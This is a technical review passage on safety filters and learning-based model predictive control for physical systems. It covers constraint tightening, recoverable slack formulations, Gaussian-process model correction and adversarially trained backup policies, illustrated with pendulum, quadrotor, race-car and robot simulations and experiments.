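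The first pendulum test used ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02. With these values, on a track that extends 1 m to either side of the centre line, the plan would have to stay within 98 cm of the centre at step 1, 80 cm at step 10 and 62 cm at step 20. The car could still use the full width, because it carries out only the first step of each plan.

The formula has this shape because it makes the tail argument work again. Suppose the model error is at most ê, so that the machine ends up within ê of z₁. If it follows the old plan with the feedback controller, the remaining gap can use up at most C√ρ^i ê of the limit at step i of the new plan, where the constant C depends on the controller and the constraints. That state was step i + 1 of the old plan, so it had to respect the stricter limit 1 − ε_{i+1}. Now it only has to respect 1 − ε_i, and the difference is

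ε_{i+1} − ε_i = √ρ^i ε

Each step therefore has enough room if Cê ≤ ε. The tail of the old plan, with small corrections, is again a valid plan of N − 1 steps.

A larger ε allows proportionally more model error, up to the point where the feedback controller stops working. But it also shrinks the space for planning, especially over long horizons. With the pendulum's values, the margin passes 100% at step 58, so plans cannot extend past that point. This limit conflicts with the need for a horizon long enough to reach T.

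### What the theorem assumes

The theorem in the first version says that for every ε > 0 there is some ê > 0 with the following property. If the filter finds a plan at the start and allows only model errors up to ê, the machine satisfies all its constraints at all times with probability at least p, whatever the learned controller proposes. The proof makes these assumptions:

- There is a terminal safe set with a backup policy.
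- The machine is locally stabilisable, which means that the feedback controller described above exists near any path the filter might plan.
- With probability p, the error bounds hold for all states, inputs and time steps at once. They also change only gradually from one state to the next.

Local stabilisability rules out some systems, such as a parked car. Turning the wheels doesn't move the car sideways, so no small correction removes a sideways error. For many machines, engineers can check the condition by linearising the model at each state and input. The proof requires only that a stabilising feedback controller exists, so the filter never runs one. In practice, the solver may still fail to find the shortened plan that the theorem guarantees exists, and the stored tail is no longer exactly right.

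The error bounds must hold everywhere at once, which is a stronger requirement than in Fisac and colleagues' flights, where 95% applied to each state separately. If the bounds hold, the rest of the proof is deterministic. The revised version also requires the bounds to change slowly enough relative to ε, because otherwise a small deviation from the old plan could take the machine into a region where the model is too uncertain.

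The theorem doesn't specify which numbers an engineer should use. Its proof contains formulas for the tolerable error, but Wabersich and Zeilinger concede that the constants in them may be hard to compute. For their tests, they chose the tightening by Monte Carlo sampling. They drew random machines from the learned model's probability distribution, along with random starting states, and simulated the filter on each. In the first version, the engineer reduces the allowed error until every simulated run stays within the limits.

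The revised version instead estimates the share of safe runs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to decide how many runs are enough. Under the usual form of the inequality, about 1,060 runs give 99% confidence that the estimate is within five percentage points of the true share.

This check is easy to carry out, but it covers less than the theorem. The random machines are drawn from the learned model, so the check can't reveal errors outside the range the model allows. The simulations also use one particular learned controller. If engineers later replace it, the theorem still applies in principle, but the evidence for the chosen numbers comes from simulations with the old controller.

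### A pendulum and a quadrotor in simulation

In the first version's test, the learner had to swing a pendulum from hanging, at 0 degrees, to upright, at 180 degrees. The angle had to stay between −60 and 185 degrees, which allowed at most 5 degrees of overshoot at the top. The learned controller applied full torque in one direction and then the other, and only had to learn when to switch. The filter planned 20 steps, or one second, ahead.

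The filter's model was a Bayesian regression, which fits coefficients to data and gives a probability distribution over them. It used the first, third and fifth powers of the angle, the speed and the torque. New data updated the model after each 70-step episode. The pendulum reached the upright position after 8 episodes, or about 30 seconds, without violating any constraints, while the same learner without a filter violated them. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

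The test supports the method more than it supports the theorem. The theorem assumes that some choice of coefficients makes the model match the machine, but gravity's pull on a pendulum follows a sine curve, which no combination of the powers in the model reproduces exactly. The filter also required the model's two standard deviations to sum to at most 0.02, and no probability p was chosen.

The revised version improves on both points. Its model includes a sine term, and its error bound uses a stated probability of 95%. But this probability still applies to each state and input separately, while the theorem requires it to hold for all of them at once.

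The new test allowed angles from −90 to 190 degrees and started from only 10 data points near the hanging position. With so little data, the filter allowed only cautious movements throughout the 120 episodes. Wabersich and Zeilinger then gave the filter's model the 18,000 data points from that experiment and ran the learner again. The filter was much less restrictive, and the learner completed a full swing-up.

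In this test, with ρ = 0.999, ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 50 steps, the tightening shrank the limits by about 99% at the last step. The terminal set shrank by the same factor, from 30 degrees on either side of the hanging position to about 0.4 degrees. So every full-length plan had to end with the pendulum hanging almost perfectly still, even if it began near the top.

The other example in the revised version is closer to a real low-fidelity model. A learner had to bring a quadrotor from a hover at 3.5 m to a landing position 0.2 m above the ground. The physics simulator represented the full vehicle with 12 state variables and four inputs. The filter's model had ten state variables and three inputs because it described the quadrotor together with an inner controller for pitch, roll and vertical acceleration. Wabersich and Zeilinger fitted this model to 60-second experiments at a safe altitude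 that gave the inner controller 100 random step commands.

The quadrotor had to stay above 0.175 m, 2.5 cm below its target, and its vertical speed could not exceed 1 m/s. The terminal set was any altitude of at least 1.5 m, so each plan made near the ground had to include a climb. The quadrotor touched the ground many times in 240 episodes without the filter, but never violated the constraints with it. The learner's score included a heavy penalty for interventions, and the filter never had to intervene in the best trajectory the learner found.

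This shows that the method can handle far more variables than a grid-based method can. It is weaker evidence for the stated probability of 90%, which is how likely the error bounds are to hold for the machine. All 240 episodes used the same simulated quadrotor and a model fitted to the same kind of data, so they amount to roughly one test of that probability rather than 240.

Racing is a harder test of whether a filter interferes too much, because a fast car is often close to the limit of what is safe. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) designed and implemented a filter that keeps a car within the track boundaries.

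### When there is no plan to find

The main objection to predictive filters is that they can fail to find a command when the system is in danger. For example, the car might brake at 4 m/s² on a wet road while its model assumes 5 m/s². The filter lets the car coast until the last moment and then brakes. One step later the car is moving faster than planned, and no plan that the model allows can stop it in time, so the optimisation problem is infeasible. Shortening the horizon doesn't help. The car should keep braking, but the algorithm has no rule that produces that command.

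A filter with a stored safety function V doesn't have this problem, because it can still apply the input that raises V fastest from a state where V is negative.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, call infeasibility the major drawback of computing backup plans at run time. Constraint tightening helps only against errors within the assumed bound. A larger disturbance or an initial state outside the constraints can still leave the filter without a solution.

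A common remedy is to soften the constraints by letting the plan exceed each limit by some amount, called slack. The filter first finds the smallest total slack that makes a plan possible, then searches for the plan closest to the proposed input with the limits relaxed by that amount. If no slack is necessary, the result is the same as with the original limits. A solution now always exists, but the machine is not guaranteed to return to safety. A plan might include a violation a few steps ahead, and the next plan might repeat that violation without reducing it.

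Wabersich and Zeilinger change the calculation so that the total slack has to fall. Write the constraints as c(x) ≤ 0, and let ξ_i be the slack at step i. At each control step their filter computes

P(x) = min [ αξ_N + Σ ‖ξ_i‖ ]

subject to c(z_i) ≤ −Δ_i + ξ_i and g(z_N) ≤ ξ_N

where the sum runs from i = 0 to N − 1, no slack may be negative and the plan follows the model as before. The margins Δ_i start at zero and grow with i. The function g is at most zero on the terminal safe set, and α is a weight.

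The growing margins deal with violations along the plan. When the machine moves one step forward, a planned violation at step i + 1 moves to step i, where the limit is looser, so the same path needs less slack, by up to Δ_{i+1} − Δ_i. The function g deals with plans that don't reach the terminal set. In a region around that set, some permitted input must always make g smaller, so adding one more step with that input brings the end of the plan closer to safety.

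If α is large enough, then from any state in a certain region outside the safe set, P falls at every step and the machine approaches the safe set over time. Inside the safe set, P is zero and stays zero. P is therefore a control barrier function with the sign reversed, which gives the method its name. A larger α enlarges the region from which the proof guarantees recovery, up to the point where the solver has numerical problems.

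The method also comes with a recipe for the terminal set, which is otherwise left to the engineer's ingenuity:

- Linearise the model around a steady state and use convex optimisation to find a linear controller with a large elliptical set that it keeps safe.
- Check the set on the nonlinear model and shrink it until it passes.

The check requires the global solution of an optimization problem that may have several local solutions. In practice, engineers start the solver from many random points, which makes finding the global solution highly probable but not guaranteed.

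A set constructed this way may be too small to serve as a filter's whole safe set. In the pendulum comparison by Wabersich and colleagues, a similar construction covered only a small part of the allowed states. A predictive filter can make much better use of a small set, because the machine only needs to be able to reach the set within the horizon.

Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated recovery in two simulations. In an unstable linear system with two state variables, the margins reached 9.5% at the last planned state before the terminal one, and the safe set still covered almost all allowed states. Every run that started at the edge of the recovery region returned to the safe set.

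The other simulation used a car model with four variables: distance from the centre line, heading, steering angle and speed. The car was supposed to stay within 2 m of the centre line at a target speed of 5 m/s, and the filter planned 2.5 seconds ahead. Again, every run shown that started at an extreme point of the recovery region returned to the safe set.

This convincingly answers the complaint that the filter has no command to send. It deals less convincingly with model error in general, because the proof relies on the model being exact once the disturbance has passed. That suits a car hit by one strong gust better than a car whose brakes are always weaker than in the model. Recovery is also more useful for some constraints than for others. A car that drifts over a lane marking can return to its lane, but slack in the distance to a wall means a collision.

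The extra calculation adds a second optimisation problem to every control step. It depends only on the current state, so the computer can solve it while the learned controller computes its proposed input. Since P changes continuously with the state, another option is to train a neural network beforehand to approximate it. The filter then only has to compare the network's value before and after the proposed input, however long the original horizon was. Researchers have tested a filter of this kind on simulated miniature race cars, but its guarantee holds only if the approximation has no error.

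## Correcting a simple model with Gaussian processes

Constraint tightening leaves room for model error but doesn't reduce it. Hewing and colleagues aimed to reduce it by fitting a Gaussian process to a crude model's errors. The controller plans with the corrected model, so near the data its plans can approach the constraints, and where data are sparse they stay farther away.

The crude model is worth keeping, even though an engineer could learn everything from data instead. A controller that uses it can run the machine from the first day, perhaps badly, and collect the data needed to correct the model. Parts of the model are also already exact. Position changes at the rate given by velocity on any surface, and relearning this with a Gaussian process would only add uncertainty. The race-car model that Hewing and colleagues use has six state variables, but only the three velocities need correcting,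 and the correction doesn't depend on where the car is on the track. With fewer quantities to learn, the method needs less data and computation.

The result is an MPC controller that pursues the task and enforces the constraints itself, rather than a safety filter that supervises a separate learned controller. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of why this can help. A machine moves along the whole numbers by −1, 0 or 1 per step and must not go below 0. It earns two points at −1 and one point at +1. A controller that ignores the constraint proposes to step from 0 to −1. A filter replaces this step with the closest safe input, 0, so the machine never leaves 0. An MPC controller that plans for both the points and the constraint steps to +1.

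A learner that trains with the filter in place could find the same answer, so the example is mainly an argument against adding filters to controllers that are already fixed. Either way, filters can use the same treatment of model error. Engineers can keep the corrected model and its margins and change only the optimisation objective, from doing the task to staying close to a proposed input.

### Learning the error from residuals

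The model is

x(k+1) = f(x, u) + B_d (g(x, u) + w)

Here x and u are the state and input at step k, f is the crude model, g is its unknown error and w is normally distributed noise. The matrix B_d maps the error to the state variables it affects. For the race car, it adds corrections directly only to the velocities, not to the position.

After every step, the controller can subtract the crude prediction from the measured state:

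y = B_d⁺ (x(k+1) − f(x, u))

The pseudo-inverse B_d⁺ undoes the routing, so each residual y is a noisy measurement of g at the point z = (x, u).

Gaussian process regression turns these measurements into an estimate of g everywhere. It rests on a kernel, a function that expresses how similar the error should be at two points. For a single input variable, the kernel that Hewing and colleagues use is

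k(z, z′) = σ_f² exp(−(z − z′)² / 2ℓ²)

The number σ_f is the typical size of the error, and the length scale ℓ describes how far one has to move before the error changes much. Let K be the table of kernel values between all pairs of data points, k(z) the list of kernel values between z and each data point, and σ² the noise variance. The estimate and its variance at z are

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

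Σ(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

Suppose the braking car from earlier has a single measurement: at 10 m/s, the brakes delivered 1 m/s² less than the model predicted. With σ_f = 1 m/s², a noise level of 0.1 m/s² and a length scale of 5 m/s, the estimated loss at 10 m/s is 0.99 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.1. At 15 m/s it is 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.80. At 25 m/s the estimate is practically zero and the standard deviation is 1, as they would be without any data.

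The variance formula uses only the positions of the data points and the settings σ_f, ℓ and σ, not the measured values y, so bad settings can make the variance too small. For the race car, Hewing and colleagues chose the settings that made the recorded data most probable.

Computing time is the other difficulty. The time needed to compute each variance grows with the square of the number of data points, and the planner needs a variance at every step of every plan it evaluates. Hewing and colleagues therefore summarise the data with ten points placed along the previous plan. The summary is poor far from that plan, but the next plan will usually be close to it.

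### From uncertainty to stricter limits

Predicting one step ahead is easy because the controller knows the current state. From the second step on, the input state to the Gaussian process is uncertain. The predicted state is then no longer normally distributed, and its distribution generally has no exact formula. Hewing and colleagues approximate it by a normal distribution at every step and track only its mean m and variance P.

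Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control*, derive the update line by line. For inputs fixed in advance it is

m_{i+1} = f(m_i, u_i) + B_d μ(m_i, u_i)

P_{i+1} = (F + B_d D) P_i (F + B_d D)ᵀ + B_d (Σ + Σ_w) B_dᵀ

F and D are the derivatives of the crude model and of the learned correction with respect to the state, and Σ_w is the variance of the noise. The first term of P carries forward the existing uncertainty, and the second adds the uncertainty from the Gaussian process and the noise at this step. Dropping D reduces computation but can make P too large or too small.

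To turn the variance into a margin, Hewing and colleagues use probabilistic reachable sets. Such a set, for step i, contains the difference between the real and the predicted state with probability at least p. The planner then keeps the mean far enough inside the constraints that any difference in the set is harmless. For a single constraint of the form hᵀx ≤ b, called a half-space constraint, the stricter limit is

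hᵀm_i ≤ b − Φ⁻¹(p) √(hᵀP_i h)

The square root is the standard deviation in the direction of the constraint. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations needed for probability p, about 1.64 for 95% and 2 for 97.7%.

Suppose the braking car approaches the obstacle at 10 m/s on a wet road, and there is enough data to estimate its deceleration as 4 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². A full stop takes 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps, after which the update gives a standard deviation of about 0.14 m for the final position. To avoid the obstacle with 97.7% probability, the car must plan to stop at least 0.29 m before it, so it has to start braking 12.8 m away. Under the crude model, the car would have started braking at 10 m and hit the obstacle. With a worst-case bound of 3 m/s² on the model's error, it would have had to start at 25 m.

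The margin in this example is too small because the update treats the Gaussian process's errors as independent at each step of a tenth of a second, so they partly cancel. On a wet road, the error persists from one step to the next. If the deceleration is 3.8 m/s² throughout, just one standard deviation below the estimate, the car needs 13.2 m to stop and hits the obstacle. Treating the error as constant gives a standard deviation of 0.63 m in the stopping distance and a margin of 1.25 m.

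Constraints usually come in groups, such as the walls of a room. The chance of violating at least one of n constraints is at most the sum of the individual chances, so each may use up (1 − p)/n, and the level for each is

1 − (1 − p)/n

With four walls and an overall probability of 95%, each wall needs 98.75%, or 2.24 standard deviations instead of 1.64. (Hewing and colleagues print this level as p/n, evidently a slip, since with four walls that would loosen the limits.)

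### An underwater vehicle and a race car

The first test was a simulation of an underwater vehicle that had to raise its pitch to 30 degrees, return to level and then raise it to 45 degrees. Its pitch was not allowed to fall more than 10 degrees below the target. The crude model was linear and left out the friction that matters in larger movements. The controller began with no real data, added a measurement every half second and kept the latest 30. Its margins were two standard deviations, which allowed a 2.28% chance of violating each constraint at each step.

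For comparison, Hewing and colleagues ran an MPC controller with the linear model alone. It broke the pitch limit at both upward changes of the target, although the penalties for doing so were high enough that it would have respected the limit whenever that was possible according to its model. The controller with the Gaussian process respected the limit much better. At the first change, it had no data about the movement ahead, and it planned with a visible margin towards the end of its horizon. Its largest errors came during the changes of target, where the Gaussian process also predicted the most uncertainty.

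The second test used real remote-controlled race cars, which had to drive around a track as fast as possible without touching the edges. The controller planned 0.6 seconds ahead, in 30 steps of 20 milliseconds. In the first 20 laps, which used the crude model, the car drove erratically and had several small collisions with the track boundaries. Hewing and colleagues then trained the Gaussian process on 325 data points and ran another 20 laps.

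| | Crude model | With Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Mean model error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Plans ready within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The car drove faster and much more consistently, and almost all of the recurring problems in the line it took disappeared. This was a considerable engineering achievement, because earlier controllers of this kind had mostly run on small, slow systems.

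The experiment provides less evidence about safety. Hewing and colleagues acknowledge that the crude model was poorly tuned, so adjusting its tyre coefficients might also have produced some of the gain. The second controller had both a better model and safety margins, and no run used one without the other. The first controller also missed its computing deadline in nearly a quarter of all steps, which may have made its driving worse.

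A better model can help a lot even without margins. Wang and Zhang describe field tests in which three robots drove a total of 3 km off-road with a controller that used only the mean of the Gaussian process, not its variance. The robots followed their paths more accurately than before. Caution may also have helped the race car. With the crude model, it reached higher top speeds but then often got into trouble when braking for a slow corner.

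The margins were thin and applied only to the first 20 of the 30 planned steps. After that, only the mean predicted position had to stay on the track. The margins' size came from a chi-squared value of 1, which in two dimensions corresponds to a probability of about 39%. A 95% set would need a value of 5.99 and margins 2.4 times as wide. The chance of staying on the track was higher than 39%, since only errors towards the nearer edge matter. But if the plan ran along the stricter limit and the uncertainty was greatest in the direction of the edge, the chance of leaving the track at that step would still be about 16%.

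The car also stayed close to its data, which came from the same track. The simulated submarine is a better test of caution where data are sparse, but it is only one simulation.

Hewing and colleagues chose practical approximations "at the cost of strict guarantees" because they considered existing strict methods for predicting several steps ahead to be typically very conservative and demanding to compute. Their optimisation problem also has no terminal safe set, so nothing ensures that a plan exists at the next step. Wang and Zhang point out that a Gaussian process and its variance don't by themselves guarantee that constraints hold. Such a guarantee also requires assumptions about the model error and something like a terminal set or a backup controller.

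### The strict alternative

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) supplies those missing parts. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine never violates a constraint, however long it operates. Limiting the probability of a violation at each step is a far weaker guarantee. At ten steps a second, the underwater vehicle could break a constraint every 4.4 seconds on average and still meet its limit of 2.28% per step.

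The guarantee starts from an assumption about the shape of the unknown error g. It must be a function that the chosen kernel can build, and its complexity, measured by a quantity called the RKHS norm, must not exceed a known number B. A theorem then gives a factor β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z) for all z at once

where σ(z) is now the standard deviation of the Gaussian process and

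β = B + 4λ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here, λ is an upper limit on the measurement noise, and γ measures how much could be learned about g from the data. The bound holds everywhere at once, so an error that persists from step to step does not invalidate the argument, unlike in the braking example.

The planner then predicts an ellipsoid at each step instead of a normal distribution. If the state is in one ellipsoid and the bound on g holds, the next state is certain to be in the next ellipsoid. Every ellipsoid must satisfy the constraints, and the last must lie inside a safe region with a known backup controller. As in a predictive safety filter, the system follows the rest of the old plan whenever the planner finds no new one, which is safe because the old ellipsoids remain valid.

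Certainty makes the ellipsoids grow. In one dimension, their radius r follows

r_{i+1} = (a + L) r_i + βσ + c r_i²

Here a is the factor by which the crude model multiplies a deviation, L is the maximum rate at which g can change with the state, and the last term covers the linearization error. With a = 1, L = 0.1, βσ = 0.01 and the last term omitted, the radius is 0.16 after 10 steps, 0.57 after 20 and 11.6 after 50. If L were zero, it would reach only 0.5 after 50 steps.

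If a feedback controller corrects deviations so that a falls to 0.8, the radius in this example never exceeds 0.1. Koller and colleagues include such feedback in the prediction, but the squared term can still make the ellipsoids grow without bound once they are large enough.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay near upright while the controller collected as much information about it as possible. The crude model had too low a mass and no friction. With a horizon of one step, the pendulum could barely leave its safe region. Four steps worked best, and at five the predicted ellipsoids were so large that exploration was slower at first. By contrast, Hewing and colleagues planned 30 steps ahead for the race car, and the predictive filters of Wabersich and Zeilinger used up to 50.

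The longer version of the work, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, offers ellipsoids that can be smaller because they follow the slope of the learned correction. It also uses two plans that must begin with the same input. The shorter plan uses strict ellipsoids to prove that the machine can get back to safety, and the longer one uses ordinary normal distributions to plan for the task. In the 2018 pendulum tests, this combination collected more information at every horizon except the one-step horizon.

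However, the experiments in both versions set β to 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these experiments, and their safety depends on whether two standard deviations contained the error.

### Recovering guarantees since 2025

Recent work has mostly tried to keep the strict guarantee while stopping the growth. Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, do it with a contraction metric. This is a way of measuring the distance between two paths, paired with a feedback controller that makes the distance shrink at a rate ρ. The computer finds both before the machine starts. During planning, a single number δ then describes the size of the region around the plan that contains the real machine:

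dδ/dt = −(ρ − L) δ + G βσ + E

L again stands for how fast the unknown error can change, G scales the uncertainty of the Gaussian process, and E covers outside disturbances such as wind. If ρ is larger than L, the region stops growing once the shrinking balances the other two terms. No linearisation error builds up, because the metric applies to the nonlinear model directly. If the controller has a plan at the start, it will keep finding plans and satisfy all constraints with the chosen probability for the whole run.

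Dubied and colleagues simulated a quadrotor flying over a hill, where the ground affected its lift in a way the crude model omitted. The quadrotor had six state variables and planned 7.5 seconds ahead. In the same setting, the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues diverged after about one second, while the region computed by Dubied and colleagues stayed bounded.

Dubied and colleagues also solved a problem with learning in flight. A new measurement usually narrows the uncertainty interval but also shifts its centre, so the new interval can include values that the old one had ruled out. A plan that was safe under the old interval might then fail the check under the new one. They therefore keep several generations of the Gaussian process and use only the overlap of their intervals. If the old interval for the error is 0.5 to 1.5 and the new one is 0.9 to 1.7, the planner works with 0.9 to 1.5.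 The overlap never grows, so learning never invalidates an earlier plan. In the simulation, this approach brought the quadrotor to its destination region 6% sooner.

This is progress on conservatism, but the method isn't ready for a fast machine. Each solver iteration took 51 milliseconds on a laptop, or 89 with learning during flight. A control step lasted 150 milliseconds, enough for two iterations without learning or one with it, but the simulation allowed up to 50. The race car needed an average of 17 milliseconds for a complete plan. Dubied and colleagues also assumed β = 3 instead of computing it, and they took the limits on the slope of g from the true function, which an engineer wouldn't have. They note that a rigorous value for B is hard to get without being too cautious. Also, a contraction metric can't be computed for every machine.

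Others have looked for guarantees in narrower settings:

- Tebbe, Besginow and Lange-Hegermann (2025), in *Physics-informed Gaussian Processes as Linear Model Predictive Controller with Constraint Satisfaction*, start from a controller that treats constraints only as likely to hold. They add a sampling step that finds trajectories inside the constraints, which gives a formal guarantee for the planned trajectory.
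- *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) does without Gaussian processes and assumes a linear machine. If a plan exists at the start, then with probability at least 1 − δ plans keep existing and the constraints hold from then on.
- *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) carries the same kind of error bound over to safe sets computed in advance.

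The approximation that needs less computation is still in use. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), on batch production, tightens constraints with the normal-distribution formula. It also softens some of them so that the solver always has a solution, and notes that those constraints then no longer hold with the stated confidence.

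## Learning a backup policy against the worst plausible model

The strict planning methods all need an engineer to design a backup policy beforehand, such as stopping a car or letting a pendulum hang still. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and if its controller does nothing, the nose may drift past the permitted angle. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) instead use reinforcement learning to find the backup policy. They train it in simulation on a model learned from data, with the sole goal of avoiding unsafe states.

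A backup policy trained on the model's best estimate might rely on something the model gets wrong, so Curi and colleagues train the policy against the worst model that the data still allow. Reinforcement learning can handle far more variables than grid-based methods can, and this approach doesn't require anyone to design a terminal safe set.

### An adversary inside the error bound

The learned model gives a prediction μ(x, u) and a standard deviation σ(x, u) for every state and input. The plausible models are all functions f with

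|f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ βσ(x, u) for every x and u

Like Koller and colleagues, Curi and colleagues assume that the bound holds everywhere at once, here with probability at least 1 − δ_f. They call a model with such a bound calibrated.

Each plausible model is an entire function, so a computer can't simply go through them. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, had found a way around this. They write every plausible model as

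f(x, u) = μ(x, u) + βσ(x, u) η(x, u)

where η returns a number between −1 and 1 for each state variable. A value of 0 gives the model's prediction, and ±1 gives the edges of the interval. Since η picks numbers in response to the current state, a reinforcement learning algorithm can train it like a second controller, one that steers the model error instead of the machine. In the 2020 work this second controller was an ally. It picked the most favourable plausible model, which drew the learner towards promising places it hadn't tried yet. The safety filter uses the same device with the opposite goal, so that η becomes an adversary.

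In the earlier example of a car braking on a wet road, the estimated deceleration is 4 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2. With β = 2, the adversary can choose any deceleration between 3.6 and 4.4 m/s² at each moment. It does the most harm by choosing 3.6 every time, and the car then needs 13.9 m to stop from 10 m/s. Because the adversary can repeat the same error at every step, this method accounts for persistent errors, which the normal-distribution update let cancel out.

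This is close to the game that Tomlin and her collaborators solve on a grid, except that standard reinforcement learning algorithms work with sums of rewards or costs instead of the smallest margin during a run. Curi and colleagues therefore had to express the constraints as a sum.

### From constraints to costs

Let c(x) be a cost that is at least ĉ in every unsafe state. The expected cumulative cost of following a policy from state x is

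C(x) = E[ c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + … ], with x₀ = x

The discount γ, a number just below 1, makes later costs count for less. The pessimistic cost-value W(x) is the largest C(x) that the adversary can cause. If the model is calibrated, then with the stated probability the true cost is at most W(x).

A low enough C(x) proves that x itself is safe. Let C_min be the lowest cumulative cost from any state. An unsafe state costs at least ĉ immediately, and everything after that adds at least γC_min. So x must be safe if C(x) is below the limit

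θ_max = ĉ + γC_min

The simplest choice is a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, which makes the limit 1. The C_min term matters when costs can be negative, for example when the cost is an aircraft's pitch angle, which must not rise above zero. Without that term, negative costs later in the run could hide an earlier violation.

But this doesn't rule out later violations. Suppose the discount is 0.99 and the backup policy is certain to violate a constraint for one step, 50 steps from now. That violation adds only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, to the cumulative cost, which is below the limit of 1. A certain one-step violation at the next step would add only 0.99. A filter that checked only C(x) < 1 would approve both.

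Curi and colleagues close this gap with a drift condition, borrowed from the theory of stochastic stability. In every safe state x, the expected cost at the next state x′ must be lower than the present one:

E[C(x′)] ≤ C(x) − α(C(x) − C_min)

Here α is again an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the example, the cumulative cost rises from 0.605 to 0.611 in the first step, because the violation is one step closer, and it keeps rising until the violation happens. The drift condition rules out this rise. When it holds, the cost tends to fall, and the machine moves away from the limit.

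Since C(x) equals c(x) + γE[C(x′)], the condition can also take the form

(1 − γ)C(x) + γα(C(x) − C_min) ≤ c(x)

The first term is a weighted average of the present and future costs. The present cost has to be at least as high as that average, so the machine must be moving toward states with lower costs.

This form of the condition, which appears in one of the proofs, is too strict for the simplest cost, which is 0 in every safe state. It requires C(x) to be 0 in every safe state as well, so the policy may never violate a constraint, even with a tiny probability. Unbounded noise makes that impossible. In practice the engineer needs a graded cost that rises as the system nears danger. Curi and colleagues also recommend graded costs, but because a cost of 0 or 1 gives the learning algorithm too little information about how to improve.

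However, graded costs can make the guarantee very conservative. Suppose the cost is the machine's distance r from a resting point, distances of 1 or more are unsafe, and the backup policy shortens the distance by 10% per step. With a discount of 0.99, the cumulative cost from a starting distance r is r/(1 − 0.99 · 0.9), or about 9.2r. This is below the limit of 1 only for starting distances up to about 0.11, although the policy is safe from any distance below 1. A discount of 0.5 would extend the certified distance to 0.55.

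### A guarantee for K steps

The drift condition holds only on average, so noise can still push the machine the wrong way. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so a large enough push will eventually come. Curi and colleagues therefore define safety over a finite number of steps. A policy is K-step δ-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine satisfies its constraints now and at each of the next K steps.

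The calculation of δ starts from a simple inequality. If the expected cost after a step is at most a, the chance that the actual cost reaches b or more is at most

(a − C_min)/(b − C_min)

With C_min = 0, an expected cost of 0.2 and a limit of 1, that chance is at most 20%. Curi and colleagues divide the region below the limit into nested layers and bound the chance of moving from each layer to every other one. Applying these bounds K times gives a bound δ_K on the chance that the machine has left the region by step K. The chance that the model isn't calibrated comes on top:

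δ = δ_K + δ_f − δ_K δ_f

δ_K decreases with a smaller starting cost, which leaves a wider margin to the limit, and increases with a longer run. Curi and colleagues don't report K or δ for either experiment.

### Training the policy and running the filter

The training looks for the policy with the lowest pessimistic cost:

minimise over π, the maximum over η, of E[C(x)]

where the expectation also runs over starting states. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the backup policy π to lower the cost and the adversary η to raise it. Afterwards it keeps the policy and a neural network that estimates W.

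At run time the filter applies the input v closest to the proposed input u_L that satisfies

max over n of E[ W(μ(x, v) + βσ(x, v)n + w) ] ≤ θ

where w is the noise and each component of n lies between −1 and 1. The threshold θ is somewhat below θ_max. If the machine ends up in a state where W is above θ, the backup policy takes over until W has fallen far enough.

The filter looks only one step ahead, whereas a predictive safety filter has to plan a sequence of inputs. If the backup policy meets the drift condition under the worst plausible model, the filter can always find an input that passes its check when W(x) ≤ θ, because the backup policy's input does. The guarantee then also holds for the filtered machine, whatever input the learned controller proposes.

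Even this small problem takes some work to solve, because W and the model are neural networks. Curi and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which draws random candidates, keeps the best ones and draws new candidates near them. They use 1,000 candidates and five rounds per control step.

### Aircraft pitch and a running robot

Curi and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations. In the first, an aircraft starts at a pitch angle of −0.2 radians, and the angle must never exceed 0. The reward favours angles close to 0, so the best angles are right at the safety limit.

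The second uses Half-Cheetah, a standard benchmark in which a flat, cat-like robot with six powered joints earns rewards for running fast. Its forward speed, averaged over recent steps, must stay below 2, so reward and safety directly conflict. The joint angles and speeds alone make twelve state variables, too many for a grid.

Each experiment ran for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps with a discount of 0.99. The model was an ensemble of five neural networks, whose average served as the prediction and whose disagreement served as the standard deviation. The comparison included three other methods:

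- Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard learning algorithm that ignores constraints.
- A Lagrangian version of SAC adds a penalty for violations and adjusts its weight during training.
- Safe-CEM plans under constraints with a learned model.

In the pitch task, only the filter avoided all violations, and its rewards were comparable to those of the other methods. In Half-Cheetah, both the filter and Safe-CEM avoided all violations. Their rewards were slightly lower than those of the two methods that violated the constraint, and the filter's rewards were higher than Safe-CEM's.

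Curi and colleagues attribute the difference to the backup policies that the tasks require. Half-Cheetah slows down if it does nothing, so almost any method has a safe fallback. The aircraft has no such fallback, so it needs the learned policy. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't test it directly. None of them kept the same filter and changed the backup policy, and none used a policy trained on the average model instead of the worst one, so the benefit of the adversary wasn't measured.

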